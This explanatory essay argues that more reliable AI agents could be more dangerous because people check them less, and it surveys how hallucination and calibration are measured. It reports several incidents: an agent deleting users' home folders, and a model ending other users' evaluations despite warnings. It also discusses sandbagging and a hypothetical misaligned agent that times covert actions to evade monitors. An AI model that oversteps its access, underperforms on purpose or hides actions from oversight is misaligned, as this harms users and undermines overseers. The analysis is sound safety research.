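# Hallucination, calibration and the risks of unsupervised AI

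## What is the argument that more reliable AI could be more dangerous?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes present false or unsupported statements as true, which researchers call hallucination. For example, someone asks a chatbot when the local swimming pool closes on Sundays, and it answers "6 p.m." even though the pool doesn't open on Sundays. If the chatbot had said it didn't know, that would have been abstention, which means declining to answer or to act.

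A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred quiz answers, about eighty should be correct. If only fifty are, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Self-knowledge here means a model's wider ability to judge its own chance of being right or of completing a task. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

A model can hallucinate less without answering more questions correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer right, 22%, but it abstained on 52% and so got only 26% wrong.

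An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent asked to book a weekend in Lisbon searches for flights, compares hotels and fills in the booking forms. If it also pays before the traveller has looked at the dates, it is operating unsupervised, meaning that nobody checks its work before it takes effect. Programmers already let agents work this way, sometimes with harmful results. In July 2026, Willison (2026) relayed Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of why OpenAI's coding agent Codex had deleted some users' files. The agent had tried to redirect the setting that points to the user's home folder and, in what Sottiaux called an honest mistake, deleted the home folder itself. This happened mostly to people who had given the agent full access, with no automatic review and no sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a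 program can touch).

Most researchers who work on such failures want to remove them so that people can hand over more work to AI. For example, in *Agentic AI in the Wild*, Chrysos, Li and colleagues, the organisers of a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, list scheduling meetings, booking travel, managing workflows and assisting in research as work that agents are taking on. They regard hallucination as worse in agents than in chatbots because an agent makes a sequence of decisions without continuous human oversight. They call the goal "reliable autonomy" and treat it as simply a benefit.

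### The five premises

The argument that reliability could be dangerous starts from the same observation and goes somewhere else with it.

1. Errors and overconfidence now limit how much work agents can do unsupervised.
2. Both are falling.
3. As they fall, people delegate more, meaning that they hand tasks to agents and check less, and agents manage more of the work alone.
4. Delegation gives AI systems reach (accounts, tools, code, money) and removes the checks that used to catch their failures.
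5. The other sources of harm, such as misuse, unintended goals and recklessness, do not shrink in step with the errors.

If all five hold, total harm can grow while every single answer becomes more trustworthy.

The claim about present limits is the least controversial. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment from February 2026, current techniques lower failure rates but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. It is less certain that errors and overconfidence are both falling. Techzine reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini broke a trend of each new model hallucinating slightly less than the last; o3 made more claims overall, so it made more correct claims and more incorrect ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found overconfidence in every model they tested, with a downward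 trend only among Anthropic's Claude models.

An agent that could identify its own doubtful steps might finish longer jobs alone, even if its raw error rate stayed the same, because it could put extra effort into those steps. People, who are not all that reliable either, get reliable results this way. When they notice they are unsure of a step, they run a test, ask a colleague or try a different approach.

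*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, traces past incidents to tools that let agents take irreversible actions by sending emails, executing code and modifying databases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds that people become less able to monitor, understand and correct agents as the agents grow more capable and gain broader access to tools. The premise about delegation therefore covers two problems: people check on agents less often, and they may understand less of what they see when they do.

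The claim about other harms rests on the point that hallucination is one fault among many. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for smaller companies, lists it alongside incorrect tool use, excessive permissions and prompt injection, in which malicious text in a web page or an email changes an agent's behaviour. Each fault needs its own remedy. Citations and test sets help prevent invented facts, for example, but they don't address the risk of an agent having the payroll password.

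In an invented example, a firm gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month and checks 900 of them. The agent makes an honest error in 5% of tasks and does something worse, such as bypassing a security restriction, in 0.1%. If checking catches everything, about 5 honest errors and 0.1 worse events slip through each month. Honest errors then become a hundred times rarer, and the firm responds by giving the agent 10,000 tasks a month and leaving 9,000 unchecked. About 4.5 honest errors now slip through, almost as many as before, but the worse events rise from 0.1 to 9, although the agent is no more prone to them. That figure would be 1 if the firm still checked nine tasks in ten. If the worse events had also become a hundred times rarer, it would be 0.09 even with 9,000 tasks unchecked, and the argument would fail.

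### Two near-complete statements

Pointers Gone Wild's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026), a programmer's blog post from July, makes nearly all of this argument. It argues that newer models make far fewer mistakes and are probably safer individually, but that as people become familiar with agents, they trust them more and connect them to more tools and services. An agent is then less likely to go badly wrong but could do more damage if it did. The post contains no data and doesn't discuss calibration.

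The other statement comes from a developer, Anthropic, which published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A system card is a company's own account of a model's tests and risks. Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned to date, meaning the closest to the behaviour its developers intended, but also as the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more remote places. The company gave three reasons: a more capable model does more harm when it goes wrong, it often solves problems in ways that a casual overseer finds hard to follow, and people are tempted to watch it less because it is useful. Anthropic itself had given the model wider access and less frequent human interaction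 than earlier models.

Most of the incidents Anthropic described were not hallucinations. In one, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end a single evaluation on a server. The model ended every similar evaluation, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. In a companion document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

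The guide analogy may not support the claim about reliability. The experienced guide is both more careful and more skilled, and it is the skill that gets clients onto the dangerous mountain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reduces the paradox to the point that more capable models can do more harm if they fail, which leaves out reliability. Greater capability may explain the whole effect, and lower error rates may merely accompany it. To separate the two, one would need to compare equally skilled systems that differ in how often they err or how well they judge their own chances of success, which Anthropic's account does not do.

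Later Claude models only partly support the premise that other harms do not fall. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour and still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively, but achieved the best result so far on an external benchmark for prompt injection. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Some faults therefore shrink, while others persist or return. This is enough for the argument if the remaining faults are serious.

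The premises do not specify who or what does the harm. Greater reliability could lead to danger in three ways, and each needs quite different evidence.

### People trust the system more

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* contains an early version of the idea, warning in March 2023 that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". Users test a model on subjects they know, find it truthful, and carry that trust over to subjects where they cannot spot a mistake. This can happen without anyone intending harm. OpenAI gave the warning while reporting that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world in the company's own tests. It called the result overreliance, meaning excessive trust that can lead to unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight. The warning concerns hallucination by a chatbot and covers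 only the step from fewer errors to less checking, so the rest of the argument should not be credited to OpenAI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later applied the same idea to agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* reports that in January 2026 he told developers he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer, but gave in after two hours because the agent seemed to do reasonable things. He worried that failures might be catastrophic but so rare that people would slide into hoping for the best. This is one person's account, and his company sells Codex. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, also called overreliance silent and self-reinforcing, though this too is an opinion.

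This route would be confirmed if people cut their checking by more than the improvement warrants, so that more harm gets through in total. Less checking alone would not confirm it, because it is sensible to check a reliable system less, as anyone does with a good accountant. Experiments that vary a system's accuracy and count the missed errors could provide the evidence, as could company records of review across several generations of models. Stable review habits would count against this route, as would evidence that people use a model's stated confidence to focus their checking on doubtful cases and so catch more errors with less work.

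### A malicious operator needs fewer people

A criminal who uses an error-prone agent, like an honest firm that uses one, needs somebody competent to read the output and discard the nonsense. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warned that more capable agents could give untrained people far easier access to severely harmful activities, because no human in the loop would be required. That warning is about capability and automation in general, while Barkan and colleagues tie the danger to self-knowledge. A failed action in a cyberattack can alert the defenders, so in their view an agent that can predict its own failures "has greater misuse potential". They cite an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 as an example of such an attack. They do not argue that people will trust agents more or watch them less.

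The argument gains support if attackers have lost time, staff or whole operations to fabricated results, and if later attackers with more reliable models need fewer people. A controlled test would give the same model the same simulated attack with and without a competent human checker. The gap between the two success rates would measure how much the model's errors hold attackers back, and it should close as models improve. A small gap from the start would count against the argument. So would evidence that the main obstacles are obtaining laboratory materials or stolen credentials, evading defenders' monitoring, or getting past the model's own refusals. Greater reliability would also help some criminals less than others. A fraudster who sends a million messages loses little when most of them are nonsense, so it would help them less than an intruder whom one mistake can expose.

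### A system with unintended goals chooses its actions better

If training has left an agent with a goal its developers did not intend, and pursuing it openly would get the agent shut down, the agent does best to act only when it is likely to succeed unnoticed. To do this, it needs discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Calibration alone would not be enough, because a model that gives every attempt a 60% chance and succeeds in 60% of them is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which attempts to make.

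Barkan and colleagues discuss a related case, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability to seem harmless. To hit a chosen score, the model must predict which questions it can solve. An overconfident model will fail some questions it expected to get right, so it will score below its target and may reveal that it is sandbagging. They conclude that poor self-knowledge limits several such risks for now, but add that calibration could improve rapidly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* reaches a similar view of Mythos Preview, concluding with limited confidence that the model could not reliably judge good opportunities for covert action.

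This argument also assumes that the model has an unintended goal. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview has no significant coherent goals of that kind, and without one, a better sense of when to act would not make a model more dangerous in this way. The argument could be tested by giving models a hidden task and a monitor to evade. If it is right, then as self-prediction improves from one model to the next, the models should attempt the hidden task less often but succeed more often when they do. The argument would be much weaker if better self-prediction on ordinary work did not carry over to covert work.

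### Where opponents break the chain

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also warns against autonomy, but it counts inaccuracy and inconsistency among the risks that grow with it. On this view, the danger is an unreliable agent with wide access, and removing any hallucination makes the agent safer at a given level of autonomy. The workshop organisers would presumably agree. The argument that more reliable AI could be more dangerous therefore has to rest on a claim about human behaviour, that people give AI more autonomy as it becomes more reliable.

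Others accept that agents will gain reach but deny that checks must disappear. *The Integrator Advantage* says companies should increase autonomy only when controls become stronger. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox*, which shares its title with the blog post, recommends designing systems on the assumption that the agents inside them are not perfectly aligned, with strict limits on data access and separate agents for separate functions. A firm that did this could delegate work without losing checks, and could benefit from the lower error rate without the added danger. Altman's two hours suggest that the rule is hard to keep.

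A somewhat unreliable AI may be safer if its users can see that it is unreliable and take more care. *Would more dangerous AI be safer* compares this to the Dutch town of Drachten, where planners removed the signs and markings from a busy intersection. Accidents fell because drivers who were unsure of the rules slowed down and made eye contact. Those drivers could see that the junction was confusing, but a hallucination looks like any other answer, and an overconfident agent gives its user no reason to be careful.

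## How are hallucination and abstention measured, and where do the scores stand?

The argument that more reliable AI could be more dangerous assumes that hallucination is falling. Whether it is falling depends partly on how researchers count hallucinations, and especially on how they score responses like "I don't know".

An ordinary quiz gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, instead grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Each question has a single answer that should not change over time. If a question asks when a bridge opened and the answer is 1932, "1934" is incorrect and "I'm not sure" counts as not attempted.

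*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) credits SimpleQA with a way to combine the three counts into one score. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses as many points as the tester chooses. The penalty reflects how much worse a false answer is than no answer, so it might be small for a pub quiz and very large for a drug dose. The two OpenAI models compared earlier got almost the same number of questions right, but with a one-point penalty o4-mini would score -51 out of 100 and the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini would score -4.

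SimpleQA can no longer separate the best systems when they can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a SimpleQA score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. It also cites an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, which leaves very little room for improvement.

### AA-Omniscience

The most current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues at the company chose these fields partly for their economic importance, since together they account for 44% of American wages.

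An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, it drafted a question about which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases have, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to Python's documentation because the answer depended on one particular source. The team also tested every question on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult.

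Only an expert is likely to answer these questions, so a model that gets 30% of them wrong may do much better on everyday questions.

The model takes the test without web search or reference documents. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then compares each response with the reference answer and grades it on SimpleQA's three-grade scale plus a fourth grade, "partially correct". For a question about the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as not attempted.

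The main score is the Omniscience Index, which runs from -100 to 100:

Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

This is SimpleQA's average with a penalty of one point. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The company also publishes accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

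The rate is the share of questions on which the model stated something false when it could have abstained, counting only the questions it failed to get right.

### An example with 100 questions

Three invented models each take a test of 100 questions. To keep things simple, none of them gives a partially correct answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Hallucination rate | Share of attempted answers that are wrong |
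|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% | 33% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 17% |
| Model C | 2 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 1% | 33% |

Model A gets only 30 of 100 responses wrong, but its hallucination rate is 75% because the calculation leaves out its 60 right answers and divides the 30 wrong ones by the remaining 40 responses. A newspaper reader who saw "hallucinates 75% of the time" would think the model was far worse than it is. Somebody who relies on the model probably cares most about the last column, which Artificial Analysis doesn't include among its main figures.

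Model B answers fewer questions correctly than Model A but has the better index, because it abstains on most of the questions it can't answer. If a colleague looks up the 40 questions it abstains on, Model B is clearly the better choice, since it gives 10 false answers rather than 30. Without a colleague, those questions stay unanswered. Because each abstention hands work back to a person, a developer can lower the hallucination rate this way and make the model more trustworthy without enabling it to do any more of the work unsupervised.

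The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose Model B learns the answers to 30 of the 40 questions it used to abstain on. It now gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. It still gives 10 wrong answers, and its index has risen from 40 to 70, but its hallucination rate has risen from 20% to 50%.

Model C shows the opposite case, in which a model gets a very low hallucination rate by hardly ever answering. Something like this seems to have happened on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September 2026. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. The name MiniCPM5-1B suggests a size of about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a model that small can't know the answers to many expert questions. But a 1% rate means it answered at most about one question in a hundred incorrectly, so it almost certainly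 abstained on nearly everything.

The index is harder to game, but it can still be gamed. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered this rare in practice, because even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

### Scores since November 2025

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported in its first results that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate (both 39%, compared with 36% for Claude) but had higher hallucination rates (64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, compared with 48% for Claude).

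Google's Gemini 3 Pro then raised the record to 13, mainly by getting more questions right, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33 by late April 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra had 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43.

Much of the rise from 4.8 to 44 in ten months seems to come from models knowing more. Subtracting a model's index from its percentage of right answers gives the percentage it got wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and had an index of 4.8, so it must have got about 31% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right in September with an index of 43, so it got about 24% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 9% of the questions, compared with about 33% for the older model.

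Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is therefore about 73%, well above the 48% of Claude 4.1 Opus. When it doesn't know something, it is more likely than its predecessor to give a false answer. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models have become less reliable, since the newer one gives fewer wrong answers overall and almost twice as many right ones. GPT-5.5 had a similar profile in April. It knew more than its peers, but according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, it also gave wrong answers more often and acknowledged ignorance less often.

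There are two smaller reasons for caution about the trend. It follows the best model at each date, so it is weak evidence about the models that most people use. Artificial Analysis also changed the grading model twice during this period, from one Gemini model to another in the first half of 2026 and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A stricter or more lenient grader could shift the scores somewhat, but is unlikely to account for forty points.

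#### Version 1.1

In October 2026, the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the first version, which developers could have used for training. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Artificial Analysis warns that the scores are not directly comparable with those from version 1.

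At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the new leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The record two months earlier was 44, but the ten-point gap reflects both better models and different questions. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the previous version, while Fable 5.1, apparently at the same setting, scores three points higher.

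Comparisons within version 1.1 are safer, and there Gemini 4 Carbon resembles Model B and Claude Fable 5.1 resembles Model A. Fable 5.1 got 68% right, which together with its index implies about 22% wrong. Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its index implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. If we ignore partial answers, roughly one in four of the answers Fable 5.1 gave was false, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon. Carbon answered most questions correctly and abstained on most of the rest, which is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that developers can reduce hallucination without making a model useless.

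Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a lower figure for Carbon and attributes it to a 7 November update of the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' page from about a week earlier lists 11% for Carbon at its high setting and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. Voss may have confused the two, or the update may have added a different setting of Carbon. He describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. This would fit Argon, which can't have got much more than 48% right, because its index was not among the top three. The 11% figure is safer to use unless Artificial Analysis confirms the lower one.

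Voss also makes the misreading described above, writing that the model hallucinates at 4.2% "on factual questions". Even if the figure were right, it would be a share of the responses that weren't correct. A model that got half the questions right would then give false answers to about 2% of all the questions.

### HalluHard

People also ask chatbots for long explanations and follow up with more questions. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests this kind of use, which AA-Omniscience doesn't cover. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. In one question, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness wants to testify that the mechanic told him the night before the crime about plans to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether the court should admit this testimony.

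The model must cite sources for its factual claims as it writes. A second language model plays the user, reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. A third model then acts as judge. It picks out individual claims, searches the web, opens the cited sources in full, including PDFs, and checks two things:

- whether the source exists and the model has cited it correctly
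- whether the source supports what the model wrote

A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it says that the answers should not change over time, so checking only that the paper was real would have missed the mistake.

The hallucination rate here is the number of hallucinated claims divided by all the claims that the judge could check. That total includes correct claims, whereas AA-Omniscience leaves correct answers out of its denominator. A true claim can count as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks the whole response for packages, functions or options that don't exist, and a single one makes the entire response count as a hallucination.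 The average across the four subjects therefore combines a share of responses for programming with shares of claims for the other three.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average of 30% when it could search the web and 60% when it couldn't. GPT-5.2-thinking had 38% with search and 54% without. These results are from February 2026 and include none of the models that now lead AA-Omniscience, so the best current systems probably do better.

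#### What web search fixes

Web search eliminates most invented sources. On the research questions, 39% of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 had a faulty reference without search, and 7% with it. The share of its claims that the source didn't support fell from 84% to about 30%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, that share fell only from 74% to 52%, even though its references became as good as Opus 4.5's. Fan and colleagues think one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a link.

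The remaining errors are the ones a busy reader is least likely to catch. A reader can expose an invented paper in a few seconds, because a search for the title finds nothing. But someone has to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't contain the claim attributed to it. The two postgraduate students who checked the judge's work needed around ten hours for just over 120 claims.

In some subjects, search didn't help. With search, the hallucination rate rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and from 26% to 29% for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming.

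The judge makes mistakes too. It agreed with the students on 97% of verdicts about whether a source was right, but on only 88% about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on about 93% of both. Small differences between models may therefore reflect judging errors, though a gap as wide as 30% versus 60% would be hard to explain that way.

#### Longer conversations and obscure facts

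Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In the subjects with citations, hallucination became more common later in the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from the first turn appeared again. This is probably because the model reads its earlier answers as part of the conversation and builds on them. That could be a problem for agents, which often work for hundreds of steps. In the programming conversations, however, hallucination became less common with each turn. These conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow down to one function, which gave the model less opportunity to make things up.

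Fan and colleagues tested abstention separately with 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers they had made up, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often abstained on the made-up items but tended to give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure titles appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess, while made-up titles don't appear at all. If so, a model is most likely to mislead people about subjects its training data barely covers, and a test made up only of invented items would overstate how reliably it abstains.

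### Why one score can't stand for all

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the first results of AA-Omniscience, at 26%. In HalluHard, its rate was 80%, the third-worst of 17 configurations. The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. But Haiku was also apparently less cautious in HalluHard, which asks for a detailed answer with citations, than in AA-Omniscience, which explicitly invites the model to abstain. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on short questions than in long answers.

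The gap is even wider for the GPT-5 family. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues report a hallucination rate as low as about 1% without web search. The lowest rates in OpenAI's own chart for the test are also around 1%. On HalluHard, also without search, the rates were 72% for GPT-5 and 65% for GPT-5-thinking. A company could truthfully advertise the 1% rate, but a lawyer who relied on it for case research would be badly misled.

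A model can also gain knowledge without getting better at rejecting nonsense. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them, about the same as GPT-5.4, and that the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro pushed back on only about 35%.

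Developers know these tests and have reasons to do well on them. Artificial Analysis released 600 of its original questions partly to help developers build more reliable models, and it counts the hallucination rate towards its overall ranking of AI models. If a developer trains a model to abstain on short expert questions, its score will improve, and this may or may not help when somebody asks for a ten-page market analysis. (Most other tests still give no credit for abstaining, which is one explanation of why models guess.)

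Still, the rise in the AA-Omniscience index and the results of HalluHard make it likely that the leading models give fewer false answers than those of a year ago, at least to hard factual questions. HalluHard found that larger and newer models within a family tend to hallucinate less. Without search, GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 65%, and its successor GPT-5.2-thinking had 54%. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the task, and it comes more from greater knowledge than from a greater tendency to abstain, though Gemini 4 Carbon is a promising exception.

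### Answers and actions

AA-Omniscience and HalluHard grade only what a model writes, but the danger in the argument comes from agents that act. Knowing when to decline an action is a different skill from knowing when to decline a question. An agent can also cause damage without stating anything false. When Codex deleted people's home folders, the problem was a command with an unintended effect, which no test of factual knowledge would have caught.

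The programming part of HalluHard comes closest, because an agent might run the code that the judge examines, though the judge only reads it. In real use, calling a function that doesn't exist usually produces an error message immediately, and the agent can then correct the call. HalluHard may therefore make coding agents look worse in this respect than they are. It also misses the more worrying case of code that runs without errors but deletes the wrong files.

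Artificial Analysis runs other tests that are closer to real work. In its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, agents write legal documents from case files, and a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit. AutomationBench-AA gives agents 657 tasks in simulated office software such as Gmail and Slack. Each task has objectives and guardrails, and an agent that breaks a guardrail scores zero for the task. An agent that recognises the risk and stops before completing any objective also scores zero, so this test has the same weakness as an ordinary quiz, where abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer.

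## Can a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

A model needs some estimate of its own chance of success to stop before a risky step or to abstain on a question it would get wrong. Researchers have studied this mostly with quiz questions, because the answers are easy to mark. Models have some information about their own errors, but it is patchy, and the usual training makes many of them express it badly.

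### Calibration and discrimination

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines the three measures that appear in most of this work. Each measure needs a list of answers, the confidence q the model gave each one (from 0 to 1), and the outcome a, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares confidence with success in each bin:

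ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Zero is perfect. A model that gives 90% to every answer and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of 0.3.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (q − a)²

Lower scores are better here too. A model that is always certain and always right scores 0, and one that gives everything a 50% probability scores 0.25.

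AUROC measures discrimination. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = probability that the right answer has the higher confidence + ½ × probability of a tie

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Here are three invented models that each get 80 of 100 questions right.

| Confidence the model gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
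|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 99% on the 80 right answers, 85% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1 |

The model that always gives 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an editor find its 20 errors. If she had time to check only 20 answers, she would have to choose them at random and would catch about four errors. The model in the middle row gives 95% to some answers and 20% to others, so she could check the 20 doubtful ones and catch 16 errors. The model in the bottom row is badly calibrated, because it gives 85% to answers that are always wrong. But an editor who knew this could catch every error by checking the answers below 90%.

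Poor calibration is easier to correct from outside the model than poor discrimination. A company with records of past work can learn that a certain model's answers are usually wrong when it states 85% confidence, and adjust for that. But if the model gives the same confidence to its right and wrong answers, no adjustment to those figures will separate them.

### How researchers read confidence from a model

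A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probability of the token "B" as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well for models that reason at length before they answer. By the time such a model writes "B", its reasoning has already reached that answer, so the probability is close to 100% even if the reasoning was weak. When Damani and colleagues tried this on a reasoning model, the probabilities were far too high (an ECE of 0.36), but they still ranked the answers fairly well (an AUROC of 0.72, the best of any method they tested on that task). Open questions add another problem because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer.

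Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of its answer. The training data contain many examples of people saying how sure they are, and a model may write "90%" because a person would write it in the same context.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Researchers at OpenAI asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for the birthday of their colleague Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Disagreement like this is a good warning sign. The method misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as a popular misconception that appears thousands of times in its training data. It also takes several times as much computation, and it suits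 questions better than actions, because an agent shouldn't repeat an action such as deleting a folder just to compare the results.

Finally, researchers can let the model abstain or pass a question to somebody else, and check whether it does so on the questions it would have got wrong. This method relies on the model's behaviour rather than its stated confidence, and is the closest of these methods to real use. However, behaviour also depends on how inclined the model is to answer. A model that training has made strongly inclined to answer may attempt a question even when it has a usable signal that it will fail.

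### Before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an influential early study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, with encouraging results.

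They also trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer before proposing one. This is closer to the estimate an agent needs when deciding whether to start a job. The estimates rose, as they should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint towards the solution. But they carried over only partly to new tasks, where they were poorly calibrated.

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, the developers turn it into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

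The charts show GPT-4's token probabilities for the options A to D. These probabilities can become too high and still be lower for the answers that are more likely to be wrong, so the charts don't show that GPT-4 lost its information about which answers were doubtful.

### Metacognition experiments

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states. Psychologists can't ask animals how sure they are, so they test for metacognition by letting an animal skip trials and checking whether it skips the ones it would fail. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at ICLR in 2026, adapts this method for language models.

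He first tested each model on two sets of hard questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form: 447 science questions from a benchmark called GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA. Each model then played the Delegate Game, in which it could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record on similar questions it had seen. The aim was for the team to get as many questions right as possible. A model that could tell which questions it would get wrong would pass those to the teammate and answer the rest.

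A model might also play well by noticing that long questions, or questions about chemistry, tend to be hard. Ackerman therefore used statistics to remove the influence of such visible features, then measured the remaining correlation between a model's choice to keep a question and whether it had answered that question correctly in the first test. A correlation of 0 would mean no self-knowledge beyond those features, and 1 would mean perfect self-knowledge. The highest correlation across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

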